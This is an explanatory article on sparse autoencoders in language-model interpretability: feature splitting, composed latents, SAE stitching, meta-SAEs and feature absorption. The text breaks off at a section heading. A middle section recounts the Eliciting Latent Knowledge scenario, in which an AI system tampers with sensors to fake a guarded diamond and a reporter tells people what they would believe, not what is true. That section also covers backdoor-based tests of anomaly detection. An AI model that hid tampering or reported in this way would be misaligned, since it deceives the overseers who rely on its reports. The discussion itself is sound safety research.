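# Feature splitting, and whether sparse autoencoders give a unique list of what a language model represents

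## What a sparse autoencoder does, and why a unique list of features was wanted

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Any information the model has extracted from the text by a given point must be present in the activations in some form, but a person looking at the numbers sees nothing recognisable. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on these activations, that rewrites each list of numbers as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. People can describe what many of these entries respond to. For example, one responds to text about rugby and another to text about the Android operating system.

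Sparse autoencoders are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the method builds on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning, and that Hinton and colleagues were discussing in 1986 how a network can spread one concept over many units. The method drew attention around 2023 because researchers hoped that the dictionary might be the list of things a model represents, and that the list would be the same whoever trained the autoencoder.

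### Activations, directions and superposition

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that is still a common test subject, the vector has 768 entries.

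Researchers have tried to interpret models one neuron at a time, where a neuron is a single number that a layer computes. This worked poorly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation rests on two hypotheses. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents a feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is about rugby") as a direction in the space of activations, and that the feature's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, and those directions need not line up with neurons. This is a working hypothesis and may not hold for every feature.

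Under the superposition hypothesis, a model can also represent more features than its activations have entries, by using directions that are not quite at right angles. For example, activations with two entries can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is present, the activation points along its direction, so the feature is easy to read off. If the first two are present together, each at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and measuring it along either direction gives 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero. The arrangement therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. They rarely do in text, because most sentences don't involve any given topic, such as rugby. A space with hundreds of dimensions also has room for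 many directions that are nearly at right angles.

In this picture, a single neuron is hard to interpret because many feature directions have some component along it. The remaining problem is to recover those directions from the activations alone.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries and a dictionary of $m$ latents,

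$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder, which turns the activation into a code of $m$ numbers, one for each latent. A latent fires when its number is above zero. The function $\sigma$ keeps the numbers from going negative and sets most of them to zero. The second equation is the decoder. Every latent has a decoder direction, which is a column of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's number in the code, plus a constant. A latent is something the autoencoder learned, whereas a feature is something the language model represents, whether or not any latent matches it.

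Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small over a large body of text:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f})$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, added up over the activation's $n$ entries. The second penalises codes that use many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Some versions add a third term to reactivate latents that have stopped firing.

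Sparse autoencoders commonly enforce sparsity in one of four ways. The early version applies a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and penalises the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 norm). TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and zeroes the rest, which makes a penalty unnecessary. BatchTopK keeps the $b \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $b$ inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others, and switches to a fixed threshold after training. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents.

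The three directions from the superposition example can serve as the decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder with three latents, ReLU and the L1 penalty. In this example, the encoder uses the same directions with a bias of −0.1 for each latent, and the decoder's constant is zero. For the activation (2, 0.3), the encoder computes 1.9 for the first latent, −0.84 for the second and −1.36 for the third. The ReLU zeroes the negative values, so the code is (1.9, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is 1.9 times the first direction, or (1.9, 0). This differs from the activation by 0.1 in the first entry and 0.3 in the second, so the squared error is 0.10. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.38 and the loss is 0.48.

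Without the bias, the first latent would fire at 2. The error would fall to 0.09 but the penalty would rise to 0.40, for a total of 0.49, so training leads to the value that is slightly too low. This shrinkage is a known fault of the L1 penalty, and Leask and colleagues say the conflict behind it, between low error and a low penalty, motivated the newer variants. The 0.3 that the code misses entirely could be noise or a fourth feature for which the dictionary has no latent, and the loss is the same in either case.

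Real dictionaries are much larger. One that Leask and colleagues trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small has 49,152 latents, of which about 42 fire on an average token (this average is called the L0). That is fewer than one in a thousand. A standard check on quality is to replace the real activation with the reconstruction and run the rest of the language model on it. With this dictionary, the model kept 97.8% of the improvement in prediction loss that the real activation provides over a vector of zeros. This is good evidence that the dictionary as a whole captures most of what the model uses at that layer. It is much weaker evidence about any single latent, because the autoencoder's training loss is low for any set of directions that reconstructs the activations accurately and sparsely, whether or not each direction is meaningful.

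### How a latent gets its label

Researchers work out what a latent means after the autoencoder is trained. They run the language model over a large corpus, record where the latent fires, and collect the passages on which it fires most strongly. People often inspect these on a dashboard, which also lists the next tokens that the latent makes more or less likely. Nobody can read through tens of thousands of latents, so a language model usually writes the labels. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini passages that activate a latent to varying degrees and asked it for an explanation that fits the pattern.

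Researchers often check such an explanation with a detection score. A second language model is given the explanation and a mix of passages, and has to pick out the ones on which the latent fires. If the mix has ten passages where the latent fires and ten where it doesn't, and the model picks out eight of the first ten and correctly leaves out nine of the second, its balanced accuracy is the average of 0.8 and 0.9, or 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5.

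A high score means that the label predicts the latent's behaviour on passages like those in the test, but other labels might predict it equally well. If two properties always occur together in the corpus, a label that names either of them gets the same score. Strong activations can also give a misleading idea of what the weak ones have in common. Leask and colleagues themselves describe the association of latents with interpretable concepts as an open problem. Still, the procedure requires few resources and can produce a labelled list, or feature inventory, for an entire dictionary.

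### Canonical units

A rough inventory of features is useful for many purposes, but it must meet stricter conditions to count as *the* list of what a model represents. Leask and colleagues state three, calling a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A unique set has no variants, so independent attempts to find it should agree. A complete set includes every feature that is needed, and an atomic set contains no unit that divides into smaller ones. Neither completeness nor atomicity guarantees the other, so a list that covers everything may still have entries that divide further.

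The hope for such a list has mostly faded. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, who worked out the superposition hypothesis in small models, saw listing a model's features as a goal, and Chris Olah still expressed that hope in 2023. Such a list would be useful for safety. Examples can show that a model represents something, but showing that it does *not* represent something, such as a plan to deceive its user, requires checking everything it represents. Leask and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary might find the "true features".

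Leask and colleagues conclude the opposite, that larger dictionaries alone are unlikely to yield a canonical set of features. In a larger dictionary, narrower latents replace the broad ones found in a small dictionary, an effect called feature splitting. The list also changes with the random seed used to start training.

### The diamond in the vault

Whether this matters depends on what the list is for. One demanding use comes from an AI alignment problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. "Latent" here means that the model has the information but may not report it, and is unrelated to an autoencoder's latents.

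In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A model called the predictor takes in what the camera shows and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like. Some of those actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks fine. If the predictor correctly predicted what a tampered camera would show, its computation must have taken the tampering into account, and in that sense it "knows" about it.

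The natural remedy is to train a reporter, an additional part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The training data cover only cases that people understand, because people can't supply the right answers in others. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would fit these data. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses the predicted video to work out what a person watching it would believe.

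The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answer and earn the same loss on every case that people judge correctly. Where people have made mistakes in the training data, the human simulator earns a lower loss because it copies the mistakes. The difference shows only when tampering is good enough to fool people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that the human simulator then answers yes when asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, while the direct translator answers no. Nobody has the correct answers to check them against at that stage.

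Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to questions that already mean something to people and would have a clear answer for anyone who understood the situation. They don't formally define "knowledge", but informally, a model knows whether something is true if its behavior depends on whether it is true in a way that improves its predictions. This criterion is probably enough for the diamond, but it leaves borderline cases open and gives no procedure for looking inside a model to find out what it knows.

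### Knowledge as what explains the predictions

A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposes an approach that avoids training a reporter to answer questions. It starts from many situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. In these cases the predictor's output is strikingly regular. Millions of pixels fit together, the views from different cameras are consistent, and the diamond keeps its shape from one frame to the next. This regularity should have an explanation in terms of the predictor's weights and the kind of input it receives. If the predictor models physics in detail, the explanation might involve light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

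The usual explanation may not hold for a new input, even if the predictor again forecasts a diamond on camera. If a robber swapped in a fake between two frames, the picture would be unchanged, but the explanation would fail because the atoms were not stable. ARC states the general problem using a function $f$, the model combined with some property of its output, whose average over the normal cases is $\mathbb{E}[f]$. The goal is to find how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ the normal reasons account for on a new input $x^*$. Unlike ordinary outlier detection, this tests whether the model processed the input in an unusual way, even if the input itself looks normal.

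The proposal can be read as a definition, under which a model knows a fact if the best explanation of its predictions runs through that fact. A critic can object that this solves the problem by definition. If "the model knows the diamond is gone" only means that the usual explanation has failed, it is hard to see how the method could miss something the model knew. The objection has some force as long as "explanation" is undefined, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that it has no adequate notion yet. ARC also thinks there is a good chance that finding the explanations will prove impossible. But the approach can be tested. Researchers can look for a case where a model plainly tells two situations apart and no explanation separates them. ARC also suggests training a model with a backdoor, a special kind of input that triggers unusual behaviour, and testing whether the method recognises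 such inputs from the way the model handles them.

ARC worked on formalising what it calls heuristic arguments and did not ask for a feature list. But an explanation needs parts, and a canonical dictionary would have supplied them. If the list were complete, it would include everything the predictor used to foresee the tampering. If its entries were atomic, "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" would be separate items, and no single latent would fire for both. If the list were unique, two people who audited the same predictor would write down the same explanation and agree on whether it still applied.

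Someone would still have to label the latents. If the labelling data contain no tampering, a latent for the diamond's presence and a latent for its appearance on camera fire on the same inputs, so a labeller would describe them identically. The choice between direct translator and human simulator becomes a choice between labels, and no property of the list determines which label is correct.

Losing uniqueness causes a different problem. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for a diamond in the vault, while another uses several narrower latents, or a broad one for valuables on display. The normal explanation would then have different parts in each dictionary, and a new case could count as normal under one and as an anomaly under the other. Unless the verdicts were the same across dictionaries, a claim about what the predictor represents would depend partly on the size and random seed chosen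 for the autoencoder.

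## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

A researcher has to choose the size of a dictionary before training it, and this choice affects which entries the dictionary contains as well as how many. The most visible change is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad one in a smaller dictionary. If sparse autoencoders recovered a fixed list of features, the larger dictionary would contain everything in the smaller one plus some additional entries.

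### Early examples of splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, named feature splitting after training dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer transformer. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, which writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters in base64 strings and another mainly on digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the researchers found only after noticing that the latent responded to a token that decodes to six spaces.

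The split between letters and digits corresponds to a difference in what the model predicts. The digit latent gives much less support to digits as the next token. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. A latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose also split into versions that predict different words. The version for machine learning texts makes words such as "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, while the version for abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

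Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might find the "true features", and thought that many of these lie in tight clusters. Features in a cluster have nearly the same direction because they have similar effects on the output. A small dictionary has too few latents to separate them, so it covers the cluster with a few broad ones. On this view, the choice of size is not very important, because a small dictionary summarizes a large one.

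One of their own observations fits the conjecture less neatly. When they linked similar latents across dictionary sizes, the result was more complicated than a tree. Some latents in a larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, so latents had merged as well as split. The conjecture could still hold, because two coarse summaries of one cluster can divide it in different places. But the merging could also mean that the larger dictionary combines features that the smaller one kept separate.

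*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) compared dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents for a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. Splitting did not explain every difference, since the larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart among the nearby latents of the smallest one.

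Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it occurs in text. Templeton and colleagues checked the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The chance that a dictionary included a concept rose with the concept's frequency, passing 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. (Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary ever fired in a sample of ten million tokens.) By this rule, a dictionary needs around a billion working latents before it is likely to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. A concept without its own latent may still be represented by several latents together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

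These results did not settle whether the latents were the true features. In an update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the series where both papers appeared, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they kept finding interpretable features but had no clear evidence that these were the true ones. They left open whether features are more than a useful abstraction.

### Why a larger dictionary may combine features

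The rival explanation starts from the training loss, and Leask and colleagues illustrate it with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each by its own direction, and handles colour and shape independently. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, describes every coloured shape with two active latents. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and then needs only one active latent. "Blue square" is a composed latent, because it stands for a combination of features that could be represented separately.

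The reduction in the L1 penalty (the sum of the activations) is easy to calculate if the colour direction $\mathbf{c}$ and the shape direction $\mathbf{s}$ have length 1 and are at right angles. A blue square with both features at strength 1 gives the activation $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{s}$. The six-latent dictionary reconstructs it with two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2. Decoder directions also have length 1, so the composed latent has the direction $(\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$ and needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the smaller penalty gives the composed latent a lower loss, even though it adds no information.

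Composition is limited by the number of latents it needs. With $n$ colours and $n$ shapes, a dictionary needs $2n$ separate latents or $n^2$ composed ones. For ten of each, that is 20 or 100, and for a hundred of each, it is 200 or 10,000. With $k$ independent attributes instead of two, the numbers are $kn$ and $n^k$, while composing the attributes reduces the L1 penalty from $k$ to $\sqrt{k}$.

A dictionary of limited size therefore has to use its entries where they reduce the loss most. With a sparsity weight $\lambda$ of 0.2, and allowing for shrinkage (the slight lowering of activations that the L1 penalty causes), a composed latent reduces the loss by about 0.11 each time its combination occurs. A latent for a missing feature of strength 1 reduces it by 0.81 each time the feature occurs. The composed latent is the better use of an entry only if its combination is more than about seven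 and a half times as frequent as the missing feature. In a large body of text, many combinations of common features are that much more frequent than a rare feature. A dictionary can therefore have a latent for a common pairing but lack one for a rare concept, which is consistent with the dependence on frequency that Templeton and colleagues measured.

The example assumes that blue and square are equally strong and that blue things always have a shape. If blue is twice as strong as square, the composed latent leaves a squared error of at least 0.5. Blue things without a shape still require a latent for blue, and the dictionary may keep one that does not activate on blue squares, a fault closely related to feature absorption. Composition is most useful when two features often occur together and at similar strengths.

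If the true features come in tight clusters, the narrow latents of a large dictionary describe the model better. If the narrow latents are compositions, the smaller dictionary's latents for colours and shapes may describe it better. Both explanations predict that the narrow latents will have similar directions, so similarity alone can't show which is correct.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

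To measure how much of a larger dictionary is new, Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using the same text and sparsity penalty for each. The table gives each dictionary's size, L0, squared error, and the share of the improvement in prediction loss that its reconstructions keep.

| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Prediction loss recovered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
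| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

Their method, SAE stitching (SAE is the usual abbreviation of "sparse autoencoder"), moves latents from one dictionary into another and records what happens to the error. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A latent $i$ with direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ counts as novel if

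$$\max_j \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}'_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}'_j\|} < \theta$$

where the $\mathbf{d}'_j$ are the directions in the smaller dictionary and $\theta$ is 0.7 for the GPT-2 dictionaries. The others are reconstruction latents, which mostly represent what the smaller dictionary already had.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second dictionary, 657 (43%) have no close counterpart among the 768 in the first. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller dictionary fire on words like "suggest" and "note", on "surely" and "no doubt", and on protection and security, and their cosines with it are only 0.30 to 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller dictionary without retraining lowers its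 error by almost 10%. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, 94% of the latents had a counterpart above the cutoff, so the usual variation between dictionaries is much too small to explain the 43% without one here.

Leask and colleagues swap reconstruction latents between the dictionaries rather than just adding them, because adding them would make the stitched dictionary represent the same information twice. They draw a graph with the smaller dictionary's latents on one side and the larger dictionary's on the other, and connect each pair whose cosine similarity is above the cutoff. They then exchange each connected group as a unit. Some groups contain one latent from the smaller dictionary and two from the larger, as expected from splitting. In others, a latent from the larger dictionary connects to several in the smaller one, which suggests composition.

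The researchers moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by first adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups. Adding latents raises the L0 because more latents fire. Swapping groups almost always lowers it, and most swaps slightly raise the error when made alone. These two effects help explain why the L0 in the table barely changes beyond 3,072 latents while the error keeps falling. Leask and colleagues found the same pattern in two dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, though they had to set the cutoff at 0.4 for these.

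In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier write-up of the method, Bussmann and Leask combined GPT-2 dictionaries. They went from the smallest to the largest, kept only latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent already kept, and retrained the decoder. The result had 40,214 latents and reconstructed activations more accurately than the dictionary with 98,304. The comparison isn't fair, because the combined dictionaries use many more latents at a time. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Still, the result suggests that many entries in the largest dictionary are there to describe information that smaller dictionaries already capture, using fewer active latents.

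### What the cosine cutoff decides

Bussmann and Leask call their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. They picked it because that is roughly where the majority of latents change from lowering the error to raising it, and they note that it is close to the cosine of a 45-degree angle. A short calculation shows why the change should come near there. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the part of an activation that the smaller dictionary fails to reconstruct, and let $\mathbf{v}$ be what the inserted latent adds. The squared error changes by

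$$\|\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{v}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{v}\|^2 - 2\,\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

This is negative only if more than half of $\mathbf{v}$ is still missing from the reconstruction. Suppose the smaller dictionary covers the same feature with one latent whose cosine similarity with $\mathbf{v}$ is $c$. That latent can supply a fraction $c^2$ of $\mathbf{v}$, leaving $1 - c^2$ missing. Half is missing when $c$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

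The calculation assumes that a single latent stands in for the feature and fires whenever it should, at the right strength. Bussmann and Leask's counts show how often the cutoff and the effect on the error disagree:

| | Lowers the error | Raises the error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novel (cosine 0.7 or less) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

Nearly all the novel latents lower the smaller dictionary's error, but so do almost a third of the reconstruction latents. The smaller dictionary's counterparts to these reconstruction latents may not fire on all the relevant inputs, or may fire too weakly because of the L1 penalty. Counting every latent that lowers the error as new would raise the number of new latents from 657 to 909, or from 43% to 59% of the larger dictionary.

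The cutoff can also misclassify composed latents. "Blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so it narrowly counts as a reconstruction latent, which is correct. A latent that combines three features equally, such as "large blue square", has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them, so it counts as novel even though the smaller dictionary can already express everything in it. Inserting such a latent would raise the error. Only 29 of the 657 novel latents do this, so these cases are probably rare between 768 and 1,536 latents. They may be more common in Gemma Scope, where several latents of the smaller dictionary might jointly cover a latent that none of them closely resembles. That would explain why the cutoff there is lower, though Leask and colleagues set it from the data and don't give this reason.

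The number of latents that count as new therefore depends on the cutoff, so a percentage of novel latents is only meaningful when given with its cutoff. The conclusion that new latents exist is based instead on the fall in error, which doesn't depend on what the groups are called.

### Decomposing the latents themselves

Leask and colleagues introduced the meta-SAE to look for composition directly. It is a second sparse autoencoder, trained on the decoder directions of the first, and it rewrites each direction as a sum of a few entries from a smaller dictionary of meta-latents. In the example of coloured shapes, each of the nine composed directions is 0.71 times a colour plus 0.71 times a shape, so a meta-SAE with six meta-latents, two of them active at a time, could rebuild all nine exactly.

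The real experiment used the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each latent, and it explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The rugby latent's meta-latents included ones for sports activities, sports leagues, words starting with "R", and references to Ireland. The latent for the Android operating system had meta-latents for mobile phones and operating systems, but also a less apt one for Californian cities.

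Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a latent's active meta-latents and asking which of five latent explanations matched them best. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. This is good evidence that the decompositions are meaningful, but the four wrong answers came from random latents, so matching the rough topic would often have been enough to choose correctly. The test also isn't fully independent, because a meta-latent's explanation draws on all the latents for which it is active, including the one being tested. The effect is probably small, since a meta-latent is active for about 85 latents on average.

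Many meta-latents have directions close to those of latents in the ordinary dictionary with 3,072 entries. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with their nearest neighbours from an ordinary dictionary of similar size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. The large dictionary's latents therefore decompose into largely the same units that training a smaller dictionary on activations alone produces.

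### Does a partial decomposition show that a latent isn't atomic?

An obvious objection is that the meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained. Explaining 55% corresponds roughly to a cosine of 0.74 between a direction and its reconstruction, or an angle of 42 degrees. This cosine is barely above the cutoff the same researchers use to count two latents as similar. The sum of Einstein's meta-latents points towards Einstein, but it differs noticeably from the direction that the original latent adds.

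The part left over could be noise in the decoder direction, or it could be whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. If it is what distinguishes Einstein, the latent does have parts, but one of them is specific to him and is not among the meta-latents. Replacing the Einstein latent in the dictionary with the meta-latents would then lose information.

Still, 55% is far more than unrelated directions would give. In 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction. A fair baseline would be higher, because real activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions and a trained dictionary fits them better than a random one. Even so, the result is strong evidence that the latents share a great deal of structure.

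A meta-SAE's decomposition of features is better evidence that they share parts than that the *model* treats those parts as separate units. The conjecture of Bricken and colleagues also predicts that related features have similar directions, because they have similar effects on the output. A meta-SAE trained on such a cluster would learn the common direction as a part, even if the model never used it alone. Experiments on the model could separate the two cases, but the variance explained by a meta-SAE can't. If "blue" is a real unit, removing its direction from the activation for a blue square should have the same effect as removing it for a blue circle, even for combinations that are rare in the training text.

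The amount of shared structure also depends on how the original dictionary is trained. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several nested dictionaries at once, so the first few thousand latents have to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which encourages general features in those latents. The resulting decoder directions are less similar to one another than those of standard dictionaries, and an analysis with meta-SAEs also found less composition. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) address the same problem by penalising latents whose directions are too similar. Any shared structure that a change in the objective can remove came from the autoencoder's training and wasn't forced by the model's activations.

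Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the meta-SAE together with the dictionary and penalizes the dictionary for every direction that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, a moderate penalty reduced the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6%, but it also raised the squared error by 9.3%. A stronger penalty raised correlations by 3 to 4% and the error by 13 to 20%. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart where the data have common structure. If so, some of what a meta-SAE finds would belong to the model itself.

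Levinson's examples show that "atomic" can mean two things. A standard dictionary had one latent for the word "too", which fired whether the word meant "excessively" or "also", while the penalised dictionary had a latent for each sense. The original latent was a mixture of the two senses, whereas a "blue square" latent is a composition, which fires only when something is both blue and square. Separating a mixture produces narrower latents, but separating a composition produces broader ones, so a researcher can't use a single measure of decomposability to determine which of the two needs fixing. Separation also doesn't always make latents easier to describe. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, the combined "too" latent scored 0.73, while its replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17. Levinson also concedes that a latent for Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary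 entry even if it decomposes.

Leask and colleagues therefore have good grounds to say that a larger dictionary isn't a list of independent atoms. The meta-latents listed for any one latent are a hypothesis about its parts. They resemble the latents of a smaller dictionary, so we have no particular reason to think they are indivisible either.

### Which condition each change threatens

A larger dictionary can change the list by refinement, composition or new information, and each bears on a different one of the three conditions for a canonical list. New information is evidence that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The "make sure" latent shows that the dictionary with 768 entries left something out, and the earthquake latents suggest that even a million entries were too few for Claude 3 Sonnet. In the table for GPT-2, the error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, although each doubling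 helps less than the one before. Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small models, but the dependence on frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet also suggests that dictionaries are incomplete.

Composition counts against atomicity, and mainly in larger dictionaries, which have entries to spare for common combinations.

Refinement is evidence against a unique list of features. Bussmann and Leask found one latent for weekdays in the dictionary with 768 entries and separate latents for individual days in the one with 49,152. The direction of the weekday latent was close to the average of the directions for individual days. Both descriptions are accurate, and the training loss doesn't show which one the model uses. Refinement can also make the larger dictionary incomplete. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues point out that if a latent for punctuation marks splits into latents for commas, periods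 and question marks, the general concept no longer has its own latent, even though the model may rely on it. The concept remains only as a component shared by the narrower directions.

Someone who wants to show that a model does *not* represent something needs a large dictionary, because a small one has no latents for rare concepts. But under the standard training loss, a larger dictionary will also have more latents for common combinations of concepts, and may have lost the latents for some of the general concepts that person is looking for.

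## Checking whether a latent fires wherever its concept is present

A latent for a general concept may not fire every time the concept occurs. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to stand for cities in the United States but doesn't fire on New York or Detroit, where latents for those two cities fire instead. The latent's strongest examples would all be American cities, so its label would look right. Its precision, the share of its firings where the concept is present, would also be high. The missed cities would lower its recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which it fires.

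A detection score rarely exposes such a fault. A passage about Detroit would count against the label, but the test draws its non-firing passages from the whole corpus, and few of them mention Detroit. Someone who reads the feature inventory and sees that the latent doesn't fire on a text about Detroit might conclude that the model doesn't represent Detroit as an American city, which could easily be false.

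### A task with a known answer for every word

Recall is hard to measure for most concepts because nobody has a complete record of where they occur. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, avoided this problem by studying the first letters of words. They gave Google's Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activations at the word itself. The model does this task well, so it must have information about the first letter.

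They then trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses labelled activations to find one direction that separates the positive cases from the rest. They trained on 80% of the words and tested on the other 20%. For each letter, they also picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Usually one or two latents were clearly closer than the others.

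No dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection had latents that matched the probes. Latents in dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in dictionaries with a high L0 tended to have low precision and high recall. The researchers combined the two measures in the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z had their highest F1 at the lowest L0.

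Latent 6510 at layer 3, in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 was 0.81, which could mean, for example, a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.71. It didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. The cosine similarity between latent 1085's decoder direction and the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

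Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used this contribution by ablating latents, or setting their activations to zero. They measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while ablating any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore represented the fact that "short" starts with S and used it to answer, even though the latent that appeared to stand for that fact did not activate. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

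Relabeling latent 6510 as "starts with S, except in 'short' and certain other words" might describe the latent accurately, but it would still describe the model poorly, because the model handles "short" like other words that start with S. Which letters were affected also varied widely between dictionaries, so the exceptions depend at least partly on the dictionary.

### How absorption lowers the loss

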